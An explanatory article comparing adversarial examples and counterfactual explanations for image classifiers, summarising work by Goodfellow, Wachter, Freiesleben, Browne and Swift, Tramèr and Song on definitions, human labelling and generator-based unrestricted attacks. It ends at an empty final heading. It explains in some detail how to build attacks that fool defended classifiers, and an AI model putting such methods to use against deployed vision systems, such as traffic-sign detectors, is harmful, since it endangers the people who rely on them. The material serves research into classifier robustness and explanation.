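# Generated images that fool classifiers and generated images that explain them: unrestricted adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

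## What adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "7". An adversarial example is an input built so that the classifier's answer differs from the human label, which is the class people assign to the image. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, close to the original, that shows what would have changed the classifier's answer. Security researchers build adversarial examples to find out where a classifier fails. People build counterfactual explanations to show a user or an engineer what an answer depended on. For an image classifier, the explanation is also an image, usually called a counterfactual image.

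Early methods for making adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations changed the raw numbers of the input. Many later methods for images use generative models, which produce realistic pictures. An attacker can use one to build an unrestricted adversarial example, which is any image that people can clearly label but the classifier gets wrong, however much it differs from a real image. Someone explaining a classifier can use the same kind of model to show a changed picture that still looks like a photograph. Both search for an image that changes the classifier's output, often with the same mathematics, and researchers disagree about whether the results are the same kind of object.

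### Telling 3s from 7s

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a task small enough to write out in full. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey values between 0 and 1, so a picture is a list x of 784 numbers. The task is to tell the 3s from the 7s. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

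s(x) = w·x + b

If a positive score means 7 and a negative score means 3, the decision boundary is the set of pictures whose score is exactly zero. Every other grid of grey values lies on one side of the boundary, so the classifier labels it 3 or 7 even if it shows no digit. In a deep network the boundary is curved and nobody can write it down, but it divides the space of pictures in the same way.

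The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Here it is w, because raising pixel k by a small amount changes the score by that amount times w_k. A deep network has a different gradient at every picture, but backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, can compute it quickly. So anyone with access to the network can work out which way to push each pixel to raise or lower the score.

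Goodfellow and colleagues push a 3 towards 7 by adding a fixed amount ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. No pixel changes by more than ε, but all 784 small changes move the score in the same direction, so it rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still easily read digits changed by this much, and the added pattern doesn't look to them like anything that separates a 3 from a 7.

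Random changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than targeted ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that a classifier still got 51% of MNIST digits right when they were covered with so much random noise that a person could hardly read them. Targeted changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

The altered 3 is a norm-bounded adversarial example, meaning one that differs from a real image by no more than a fixed small amount, measured pixel by pixel. In symbols, where f is the classifier and x' the altered picture:

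‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ f(x)

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The common choices are the largest change to any one pixel (ℓ∞), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) and the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). The definition doesn't include the human label. Researchers who use it assume that a change of size ε is too small to alter what people see, but this assumption sometimes fails.

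### The shared objective

The gradient step above fixes a budget for the change and uses all of it. Szegedy and colleagues, who reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks, had instead looked for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier output a chosen class, called the target class. Finding that change exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on the target class. In one demonstration they altered a series of photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network, had classified correctly, and AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich".

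Counterfactual explanations came out of the legal question of what a company owes a person when an algorithm makes a decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start with an applicant who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan, but would have got it if she had earned £45,000. They define an explanation as a statement of which values the variables had when the system returned its score, and which other values would have produced a different score with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which they describe with the phrase "closest possible world", taken from the philosophy of counterfactuals. The applicant does not need to know how the model works internally.

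To compute one, Wachter and colleagues hold the trained model fixed and search over inputs. They minimise the distance to the original plus λ times the squared gap between the model's output and the desired output, and they raise λ until the gap is small enough. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes this search and that of Szegedy and colleagues as one objective:

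minimise over x': d(x, x') + λ · d'(f(x'), target)

Here f(x') is the classifier's output, which may be a class, a score or a probability. The function d measures how far the altered input is from the original, d' measures how far the output is from the target, and λ sets how much distance the search allows for a given reduction in d'. Szegedy and colleagues put their constant on the distance term instead, so a small constant in their version has the same effect as a large λ.

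The kind of result depends mostly on d. We can see this exactly with the 3-versus-7 classifier, because there is a formula for the closest picture on the decision boundary. Suppose a 3 has score −s, so the change must add s to the score, and suppose for now that grey values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

- If d is the largest change to any pixel, every pixel with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount, s divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The result is faint static over the whole grid.
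- If d is straight-line distance, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight.
- If d is the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), the whole change falls on the single pixel with the largest weight. With the limits of 0 and 1 back in force, it falls on the few pixels with the largest weights.

All of these distance measures put the picture on the same boundary. Wachter and colleagues divided each variable's change by the variable's typical spread in the data and summed the absolute values, because this tends to change only a few variables, which makes the explanation easier to understand. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would have produced an average score. With plain squared distance, the search returned a student whose race, coded as 0 or 1, had become 0.3. They avoided such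 fractions by running the search with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer solution.

### Keeping the search among realistic images

A data point with a race value of 0.3 is off the data manifold. For images, the data manifold is the small part of all possible pixel arrays that realistic images occupy. Filling a 28 × 28 grid with random grey values practically always produces static. Freiesleben illustrates the idea with loan applicants described by salary and number of pets. A negative number of pets is meaningless, and five million is unrealistic. An applicant with a €29,000 salary and four pets is realistic even if the training data contained nobody like that, so a point can be on the manifold without resembling a training example. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial changes mostly move images slightly outside the space of real images, and they wanted a better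 description of that space before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

A generator, a model that turns a short vector of numbers (the latent code) into an image, provides a rough description of what realistic images look like. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images from random codes, and the second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The paper's GAN also takes a class as input, so a user can choose what it generates, such as the digit 3.

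Given a generator g, one can search over latent codes z instead of pixels. The altered picture becomes g(z), and the classifier term becomes d'(f(g(z)), target). Every candidate is then an image the generator can produce. The distance term can compare pictures or codes, and a small step in the code may thicken a stroke or tilt the whole digit, which changes many pixels at once. To alter a particular real picture this way, one first needs a code that reproduces it. The generator also limits how realistic the results are, and for some codes it will produce images that nobody would recognise as a digit.

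Diffusion models are a later kind of generator. To train one, developers add random noise to real images in many small steps and teach a network to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until the image is clean. It can also start from a real photograph with some noise added, but not enough to turn it into pure noise. Denoising then tends to keep the layout and redraw the details, and the more noise was added, the further the result can drift from the original.

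Guidance brings a classifier into this process by adding a multiple of the gradient of the classifier's score for a chosen class to each denoising update, so the image moves towards that class as it forms. The multiple plays roughly the same role as λ. A larger multiple changes the classifier's output more, but the image may look less like one the diffusion model would generate without guidance. Most classifiers have not been trained on partly noisy images, so users of guidance either train a special classifier on noisy images or apply an ordinary one to an estimate of the finished image.

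### Sorting the results by human label

None of these methods includes the human label in its objective. The search stops when the classifier's prediction reaches the target, and the resulting image may look to people like the source class (the class it started from, or the class requested from the generator), the target class, or nothing in particular. The search also does not look for failures in which the human label changes but the classifier's prediction does not.

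| Case | Human label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | stays at the source class | moves to the target class |
| Real class change | moves to the target class | moves to the target class |
| Unclear image | people disagree, or see no class | moves to the target class |
| Missed class change | moves to another class | stays at the source class |

The 3 with ε = 0.25 added is a successful attack because people still read it as a 3 and the classifier outputs 7. If people see a class that is neither the source nor the target, the classifier is still wrong, so the image still counts as an adversarial example.

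As an example of a real class change, Freiesleben reprints two MNIST digits, a six and a five, from a counterfactual method. They differ in the line at the lower left, which closes the loop of the six. The classifier labels each image as the digit people see, so it is right about both. The pair shows an engineer that this classifier relies on the same stroke a person would.

You can make an unclear image by erasing the lower curve of a 3 bit by bit until half of readers see a 3 and half see a badly written 7. If the classifier has switched to 7 by then, its answer can't be called wrong, because people don't agree on a label. To allow for such images, Song and colleagues gave the people who labelled their images an "N/A" button, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put images that nobody can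 label into a separate "garbage class". Counting how often the classifier's answer changes can't distinguish unclear images from successful attacks or real class changes, because the answer changes in all three cases.

Tramèr and colleagues mainly study the missed class change. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a classifier trained to resist small changes still labels it 3. Their automated method takes a digit, finds the nearest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and copies over only the clusters of pixels needed to change the digit. For 55 of 100 images made this way, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. Those 55 differed from the originals by about 26 pixels on average.

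An ordinary network matched the new human label on 80% of the successful images, while a network built to resist changes to a few pixels matched it on 38%. Another classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. One of the researchers redrew 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier matched people's labels on 12% of them. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the same answer even for images that people now labeled differently. All of these measurements come from MNIST, so the size of the effect on photographs is much less certain. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large changes.

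A distance function would avoid this problem if it always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a function is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With it, you could take one labelled picture of each class, assign every new picture to the class of the nearest one, and never be wrong. So no d that anyone could write down in practice will guarantee which row of the table a search ends up in.

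The row an image belongs in also depends on where the search began. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) attribute a successful attack to a classifier that is too sensitive to changes that don't matter, and a missed class change to one that is not sensitive enough to changes that do. They add that, with no limit on distance, both can produce the same image. For example, people may read an image as a 5 while the classifier labels it a 3. The image is a successful attack if the search started from a clean 5, and a missed class change if it started from a clean 3. It is an unrestricted adversarial example either way, because the definition doesn't mention a starting image.

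## The dispute over whether the two are the same thing

Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial example can also be a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues regard adversarial examples as counterfactuals, though mostly bad ones. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) treat the two as mathematically identical and hold that a change explains something only if it affects features that people understand. Freiesleben thinks an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be.

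### "A counterfactual by a different name"

The phrase comes from a passage about DeepFool, an attack algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. It looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its classification, and the new classification doesn't have to be wrong. With a suitable distance function, that change leads to the closest possible world in which the classifier's output is different, so Wachter and colleagues call the result a counterfactual by a different name. They welcomed this because it meant that fast methods for computing counterfactuals on large image networks already existed.

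They still objected that most attacks change a great many pixels very slightly, whereas an explanation should change only a few variables. They also suspected that attacks produce images outside the space of real images, and they thought it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as for it to be close to the original.

Browne and Swift answer the complaint about distance with the one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai. For most of the images tested, changing one pixel could switch the network's classification to at least one other class. No change could be sparser, and a viewer can see which pixel changed, but the change doesn't explain the classification. (Wachter and colleagues cite the same attack in a footnote on sparse solutions, without discussing it.) Browne and Swift agree that people prefer explanations that pick out a few causes, but they argue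 that sparsity isn't enough to make a change an explanation.

They partly concede the point about realism. The noise in an adversarial image contains a pattern characteristic of a class that isn't in the picture, and such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. But people often manipulate images on purpose, and attackers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier. It is hard to call these images impossible when they can exist as physical objects.

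This reply rebuts the claim that adversarial images are impossible, but not the claim that they are improbable. A printed attack can exist and still be very unlike the photographs a classifier learned from. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) bases its definitions on the second claim. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples meet the same conditions, except that counterfactuals have high fidelity to the data distribution and adversarial examples have low fidelity. These definitions cause a problem when the attacker has a good generator. Suppose it turns a 3 into a slightly different but ordinary 3, and the classifier switches to 7. Fidelity is high, so by these definitions the picture is a counterfactual explanation and can't be an adversarial example, even though the classifier is wrong about it.

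### Features that mean something

Browne and Swift use the term "explanatory divide" for the puzzle that the same calculation gives a helpful answer about a loan and a baffling one about a photograph. They argue that the loan variables, such as income, already mean something to the applicant, whereas the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a picture counts as a building. The things a person would point to are spread irregularly over many pixels, and a search over pixels won't find them, whether it changes one pixel or all of them.

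A counterfactual can explain a decision even when the reason for the decision is bad. If it shows that a company would have hired a candidate had they been of another race, the candidate understands the decision and has grounds to reject it. Wachter and colleagues had made a similar point about beliefs. If a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, then "if she weren't a Capricorn, he wouldn't trust her" is a correct explanation of a silly belief.

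For images, Browne and Swift suggest searching over features inside the network. In their invented example, a picture gets the label "building" because neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32; at 0.87 the label would have been "car". This explains the label only if the neuron reliably represents hubcaps, and in 2020 the evidence on such neurons was mixed. Researchers had found one neuron that responded to many kinds of sports balls, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

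Some later papers include this criterion in their definition. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, describe counterfactual explanations as "small, semantically meaningful changes". But their results suggest that meaning can't fully explain how counterfactuals behave. They kept fixed the part of the model that turns an input into features and replaced only the final classifier. Accuracy hardly changed, but the counterfactuals changed considerably, depending on how close the decision boundary was and whether there was real data nearby. The features were the same throughout, so their meaning to people can't have caused the difference.

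### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben imagines a classifier that gives the human label to every image that has one. Given a 3, a search can still find a counterfactual, which is a similar image that the classifier labels differently, such as a 9 that looks rather like the 3. But the classifier is right about the 9 and about everything else an attacker could show it, so it has no adversarial examples. If a model can have counterfactuals without adversarial examples, the two can't be the same kind of object, even though a particular image might be both.

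The argument assumes that an adversarial example must be misclassified. DeepFool's definition doesn't require this, and neither does the formal definition in Browne and Swift, which defines both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations as the closest input that the classifier assigns to another class. Under that definition the 9 is an adversarial example, and the argument fails. In prose, however, Browne and Swift describe adversarial examples as inputs that make a network "confidently misclassify". Nobody would call it an attack to show a classifier a 9 that it correctly labels 9. So Freiesleben seems right to require a mistake, a condition that most people had assumed without writing it down.

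He doesn't discuss ambiguous images. His perfect classifier only has to be right about images that have a human label, and between a clear 3 and a clear 9 there are smudged digits that people disagree about. The classifier may change its answer anywhere among these, so the image closest to the 3 that gets a different answer will often be a smudge, not a 9. The smudge still isn't an adversarial example, so his argument holds, but it would be an odd explanation to show someone.

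Freiesleben also offers an explanation for why the same search tends to find mistakes in photographs and sensible changes in loan data. Possible pixel arrays vastly outnumber training images, there are only a few classes, and training images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another classification is therefore likely to be unlike any training image, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. Loan data has fewer variables, with simpler relations between them, and researchers often add constraints that keep the search near real applicants. On this account, an attacker gets a misclassified image largely by accident. For some pairs of attack and explanation methods, researchers have proved that the objectives coincide.

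He also disagrees with Wachter and colleagues about realism. He thinks the nearby images that fool a classifier are often realistic ones that weren't in its training data, and that the meaningless ones are further away.

Other researchers had proposed to separate the two by purpose, since an attacker wants a change that nobody notices and an explainer wants one that is easy to notice. Freiesleben points out that these aims can be reversed. An applicant may want an explanation that helps her deceive the bank without anyone noticing, and an attacker may want realistic images because they are harder to detect. He wants a definition that doesn't depend on intent.

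### Freiesleben's definitions

Take a classifier f, an input x and a distance d. Freiesleben defines five terms:

- An **alternative** to x is any input x' with f(x') ≠ f(x).
- An **ε-alternative** is an alternative with d(x', x) < ε.
- A **counterfactual** is an alternative for which d(x', x) is as small as possible.
- An **adversarial** is an ε-alternative that the classifier gets wrong, so f(x') differs from the true label of x'.
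- A **contrastive explanation** is a presentation of an alternative, in contrast to x, that a person can understand.

A counterfactual explanation is then an understandable presentation of a counterfactual, and an adversarial example is a depiction of an adversarial. Several inputs can tie for closest to the original, so an input can have more than one counterfactual.

The linear classifier for 3s and 7s shows that an adversarial example need not be a counterfactual. Suppose we measure distance by the largest change to any pixel, and a certain 3 crosses the boundary once every pixel has moved by slightly more than 0.1 in the right direction. Moving every pixel by 0.25 gives an adversarial example (for any ε above 0.25), because people still read a 3. It isn't a counterfactual, since a smaller change would have been enough to cross the boundary. Moving every pixel by just over 0.1 gives an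 image that is both.

The second picture is a counterfactual explanation only if a person can understand it, and all there is to see is faint static. So although Freiesleben rejects Browne and Swift's criterion, meaning, as the difference between the two sets of inputs, he needs something like it to get from an input to an explanation. He treats images as the easy case because one can simply display them, but one can also display static that nobody understands.

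The definitions also exclude some errors. Tramèr and colleagues turned an image of a 3 into a 5, and the classifier still classified it as a 3. Because the classifier's output didn't change, the new image isn't an alternative to the original and can't be an adversarial to it, even though it is an unrestricted adversarial example.

### Does a counterfactual have to be the closest?

Freiesleben uses a loan example to argue for requiring the smallest distance. Two altered applications would both succeed, and they differ only in that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The change of gender makes no difference to the model, but an applicant who sees only the more distant version will think that her gender counted against her.

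That is a real problem, but a weaker rule would solve it. The rule would require every change in the explanation to be necessary, so that undoing any one of them restores the old answer. The misleading version fails this test because undoing the change of gender leaves the loan approved. The test also doesn't require anyone to find the closest application.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a better argument for closeness, based on a distinction between strong and weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual is the closest input to the original that has a different classification. Everything nearer must then share the original's classification, so one example tells you about a whole region. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different classification, and it guarantees nothing about the inputs in between. The paper adds that practical algorithms do not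 solve the problem of finding the closest input.

Not everyone wants the closest point, either. Wachter and colleagues call it the ideal, but they also say that several varied counterfactuals will often be more informative, since the closest one may involve something the applicant can't change. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) report that discussions of counterfactual explanations in machine learning have mainly used an account based on "close-enough" worlds. Freiesleben himself calls closeness the minor one of the two differences. He writes that an explanation that isn't maximally close may still be relevant, but an image that the classifier gets right isn't an attack.

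### What Freiesleben leaves open

Freiesleben admits that the condition about mistakes has a drawback. It refers to the true label rather than to the model or the input, and true labels are expensive to collect or unknown. He sketches a replacement based on causal models, in which an adversarial example would be a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that alters the prediction. This requires at least part of a causal model of what makes something a member of its class. Such models are very hard to get, and he suspects they may be entirely unsuited to describing pixels.

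Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that one can check, such as "this digit is a 6", from decisions that create the fact they are about. When a bank refuses a loan, they say, there is no independent truth about whether the applicant should have got it. If so, the classifier can't be wrong in Freiesleben's sense, and there are no adversarials. Browne and Swift make this point for another purpose, but it is a more serious problem here than any Freiesleben lists. One could answer that the model predicts repayment, which is a checkable fact, although nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The condition that an adversarial must be misclassified is much easier to apply to images, because one can ask people what they see.

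He also leaves open whether a better distance function would make the search return fewer mistakes. The obvious candidate measures distance between the features that a network computes just before its final layers. He doubts this would help, partly because some of these features respond to several unrelated things. His other reason, which seems stronger, is that many adversarial examples look almost identical to the original, so any sensible distance function would rate them as close and the search would still find them. He concludes that part of the problem is that the model hasn't learned the concepts people use. If so, training would be a better remedy than a new distance function, and *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer and Buszydlik, 2026) does report that using counterfactuals during training gives a model better explanations and more resistance to attack.

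Freiesleben's definitions don't quite meet his own standard. He asked for a distinction that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but he lets the attacker choose ε, the largest change allowed. The same misclassified picture is therefore an adversarial example for an attacker who tolerates large changes but not for one who wants small ones.

### Applying the definitions to generated images

Every one of these terms except the contrastive explanation's "understandable" refers to an original x, which an image made from scratch doesn't have. For attacks, an original is easy to supply. If people call a generated image a 3 and the classifier calls it a 7, any picture that the classifier labels 3 can serve as x. The classifier labels the two differently, so the generated image is an alternative to that picture, and the classifier is wrong about the generated image. Freiesleben allows ε to be so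 large that quite dissimilar inputs count. With a large enough ε, then, every unrestricted adversarial example is an adversarial to some picture. The distance condition no longer excludes anything, and only the requirement that the classifier be wrong remains.

This doesn't work for counterfactuals, because a counterfactual is the nearest alternative to one particular input, and a generated image will hardly ever be the nearest alternative to a picture chosen afterwards. One could instead use as the original the picture that the generator made before the search began. That would explain the classifier's answer to an image nobody had asked about, which may be useful to an engineer.

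When there is an original photograph, the difficulty is the requirement that the counterfactual be as close to it as possible. For an ordinary classifier, the closest image by pixel distance that gets a different label is usually the photograph with faint noise added. People use a generator to exclude that result, so a realistic counterfactual image is usually further from the original than it had to be to change the label.

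One might reply that "closest" should mean closest among the images the generator can make. A counterfactual would then depend on both the classifier and the generator, so another generator could give a different counterfactual for the same photograph. This is acceptable if the explanation mentions it. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* argues that many counterfactual explanations are under-specified because they don't state which alternatives were considered. It proposes that each come with a "counterfactual contract" listing those alternatives, the causal assumptions, and the actions open to the person concerned.

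Even among the generator's images, a search over latent codes may not find the closest one that changes the classification, because it can get stuck at an image that is only closer than its neighbours. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with simple data. They restarted the search from random points and kept the best result, which helps but doesn't guarantee the closest one. With a diffusion model, the user also chooses how much noise to add and how strongly to guide the image, and the result can easily end up well past the classifier's decision boundary.

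So most published counterfactual images would count only as contrastive explanations. This probably includes Freiesleben's own illustration, a six that becomes a five when it loses a line at the lower left. Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which produced it, adds terms to the objective to make the result more realistic, so the image that minimizes the objective may not be the closest alternative. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) treats closeness as one of several desired properties of a counterfactual image, including realism and faithfulness to what the classifier has learned, and allows several counterfactuals for one image. It seems more sensible to drop the requirement of closeness than to rename most of the images in the field.

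An adversarial example must have a true label, and Freiesleben says that an input has none if it is unrealistic or if even experts disagree about it. The half-erased 3 from the previous section is an example of such an input. The definitions don't specify how much agreement is enough. A picture that 60% of people call a 3 would have a label by a simple majority, but not by the 70% rule of Tramèr and colleagues. The same picture can still be a good counterfactual, and it may be reassuring to learn that a classifier's prediction changes where people start to hesitate.

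### Edits that people can see and name

Browne and Swift wrote about pixels and hidden neurons, but a generator can change a picture in ways that have everyday names, such as a thicker stroke, a pair of glasses or a different background. Their account implies that changes like these can explain a classification, and this seems correct, since anyone can see which line was removed from the six. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which classifies images as private or public, describes each image with a set of concepts in ordinary language and builds its explanations directly from them.

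The account doesn't reliably distinguish explanations from attacks. Suppose a generator adds glasses to a portrait and a hair-colour classifier changes its output from blond to brown. Everyone can name the edit and still sees blond hair. The picture is an adversarial example, but it also helps explain the classifier by showing that glasses affect its output. Similarly, Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who claims two more pets than she has, because the model has learned to associate pet ownership with repayment. The number of pets is as easy to understand as income. He also mentions an attack by Ballet and colleagues, who asked experts which variables were irrelevant to a decision and then concentrated the changes on those.

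Browne and Swift could accept all of this, since they already allow that a counterfactual about race explains a hiring decision while discrediting it. But they would have to give up the idea that meaning separates adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. They would keep their condition on explanations, and Freiesleben's objection to that condition is not very convincing. He cites two methods that produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any high-level concepts from the model. One, by Goyal and colleagues, uses a differently classified image to find the regions that change the answer. But a region of a photograph usually shows something recognisable, such as a beak or a wheel, so the viewer still gets a feature they can name.

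A greater difficulty is that the name given to an edit may be wrong. A generator that adds glasses redraws many pixels, and it may also alter the skin around the eyes or the lighting on the hair. The viewer notices the glasses, but the lighting may have changed the classifier's output. As with gender in the loan example, a visible change that made no difference would then appear to be the cause. Testing this would require removing the glasses, leaving the rest of the generated image unchanged, and running the classifier again. Browne and Swift doubted whether a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps stands for hubcaps, and the same doubt applies to an edit that usually looks like glasses.

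## Digits and faces generated from scratch to fool a classifier

Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can put stickers on it, or replace it with one, perhaps smaller or in a different font, that drivers still recognise but the car's classifier doesn't. Song and colleagues used this example in 2018 to argue that a limit on pixel changes ignores much of what an attacker could do. Their definition of adversarial examples, which several later papers copied or adapted, drops the limit. They also showed how to find such examples by searching a generator's latent codes.

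### The two definitions

Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people. For an image x in O, o(x) is the human label and f(x) is the classifier's answer. T is a set of test images. The norm-bounded adversarial examples are then

A_p = { x in O : some x' in T has ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε and f(x') = o(x') = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

In words, x is close to a test image that the classifier gets right, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets x wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

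A_u = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Every image in A_p is in O and has o(x) ≠ f(x), so it is also in A_u. This inclusion holds only because the definition of A_p uses the human label. Without that label, if changing a few pixels turned a 3 into a 5 and the classifier correctly labelled it 5, the new image would be in A_p but not in A_u.

Researchers disagree about what belongs in O. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) includes any image with a recognisable class, even an unrealistic one. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) generated logos that a traffic-sign detector took for signs. The logos look natural to people, but "logo" isn't one of the detector's classes, so these images have no label under Song and colleagues' definition. Kotuliak and colleagues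 added a category for them.

### Searching the generator

Song and colleagues used a GAN with a third network, an auxiliary classifier, which learns to predict the class of both real and generated images. The generator receives a random code z and a requested class y, and is trained to produce an image g(z, y) that the discriminator classifies as real and the auxiliary classifier assigns to class y. With a perfect generator, g(z, 3) would be a realistic 3 for every z, and an attacker would only have to find a z for which the target classifier outputs something else.

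The attack starts from a random code z⁰ and changes it step by step to reduce L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

- L₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source)), which is small when the classifier under attack is confident of the target class;
- L₁ is the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over the numbers in the code, which is zero while every number stays within ε of its starting value;
- L₂ = −log c(source | g(z, source)), which is small when the auxiliary classifier c still recognises the source class.

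In an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, L₀ rewards confidence in whichever wrong class the classifier currently favours.

Song and colleagues added L₁ to produce varied images, because without it every search for a misread 3 might end at the same 3. L₀ and L₁ resemble the two terms of the objective that attacks and counterfactual explanations share. But once the code is within the margin ε of its starting point, moving it closer doesn't lower L₁, so the search isn't designed to find the nearest image that changes the classifier's answer.

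L₂ substitutes for the human label, which the shared objective lacks. The substitute is imperfect because the auxiliary classifier can assign an image to its source class even if the image doesn't look realistic to a person, as Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *AT-GAN*. Song and colleagues used the term only for house numbers and faces. They set λ₂ to zero in all their MNIST attacks, so only the generator's training and the pull towards the starting code kept a digit in its source class.

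They explain why the search succeeds by applying the linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues used for pixels to the code, where small changes to many numbers add up to a large change in the classifier's score. The argument assumes a perfect generator, so every image produced during the search still belongs to the source class.

A variant of the attack also adds a little noise to the finished picture and adjusts the noise together with the code. In both versions, if the classifier hasn't given the wanted answer after a fixed number of steps, the program draws a new starting code and tries again. It keeps only images that the classifier does not assign to the requested class, so the flip rate is 100% by construction. The success rates that Song and colleagues report measure how often people still saw the requested class.

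### How often people saw the requested class

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, chose a class or "N/A" for each image, and the majority vote became its human label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of these majority votes matched the official label. The other two datasets were SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers, and CelebA, which has celebrity faces that Song and colleagues sorted into female and male. They chose these tasks because workers would find them relatively unambiguous.

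Two of the MNIST classifiers had certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that, for most digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause a wrong answer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang built one, and Kolter and Wong built the other. The remaining classifiers used adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. The table shows the results without added noise.

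| Images | Classifier under attack | Generated images | Norm-bounded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certified (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 86.6% | at most 35.0% |
| MNIST | Certified (Kolter and Wong) | 88.8% | at most 5.8% |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained | 85.2% | 10.4% |
| SVHN | Adversarially trained | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| CelebA | Adversarially trained | 91.1% | 20.5% |

The two right-hand columns measure different things. The norm-bounded figures show how often an attacker can make the classifier get a given image wrong by changing it within a fixed limit, while the program that produced the other column could discard any starting code that didn't work. Song and colleagues say the certified defences aren't broken, since the proofs never covered images like these. Adding noise raised the rate on SVHN to 91.6%, lowered it on CelebA to 86.7% and made almost no difference on MNIST.

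An attacker could also fool the certified classifiers with larger pixel changes. To compare the two approaches, Song and colleagues raised the limit to 0.31 per pixel for the Raghunathan classifier, which gave a norm-bounded attack a similar success rate of 86.0%. They then showed people an adversarial image beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. People correctly identified the pixel-based images 92.9% of the time and the generated ones 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the Kolter and Wong classifier, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%.

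The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still spotted most of them. A conference reviewer told Song and colleagues that the pixel-based images looked like ordinary digits on a fuzzy background. Fuzz is easy to notice on MNIST's plain black background, but it might be less obvious in a photograph.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish attackers whose input must look real to an onlooker from those who only need to get some content across, such as a spammer whose picture has to show an advertisement. An odd-looking but legible digit would be enough for the spammer.

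Song and colleagues tested whether the images would fool classifiers they weren't made for. They took the digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, removed those that people had rejected, and gave the rest to five other classifiers. The three without certificates got 93% to 95% of them right, compared with over 99% on ordinary test digits. Of the two with certificates, the Kolter and Wong classifier got 84.3% right and the Raghunathan classifier 77.1%. Most of these clean images therefore exploited a weakness specific to the network they were made for. The noisy version of the attack reduced the Kolter and Wong figure to 63.0%, but the noise could reach 0.3 per pixel, three times what the certificate covers, so the noise may account for much of that drop.

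Another reviewer suggested defending the classifier by training it on the generated images. Dunn and colleagues found that this quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, whose generator never changes. Dunn and colleagues' own attack retrains its generator each time the classifier improves, and it still worked after 30 rounds.

These 2018 results all used small images. In 2019 Dunn and colleagues applied their method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They could fool a standard classifier, but when they targeted a specific class, a common image-quality score typically fell from about 70 to 12. They collected human labels only for digits. Later attackers turned to diffusion models, which produce much better photographs.

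### The images that people rejected

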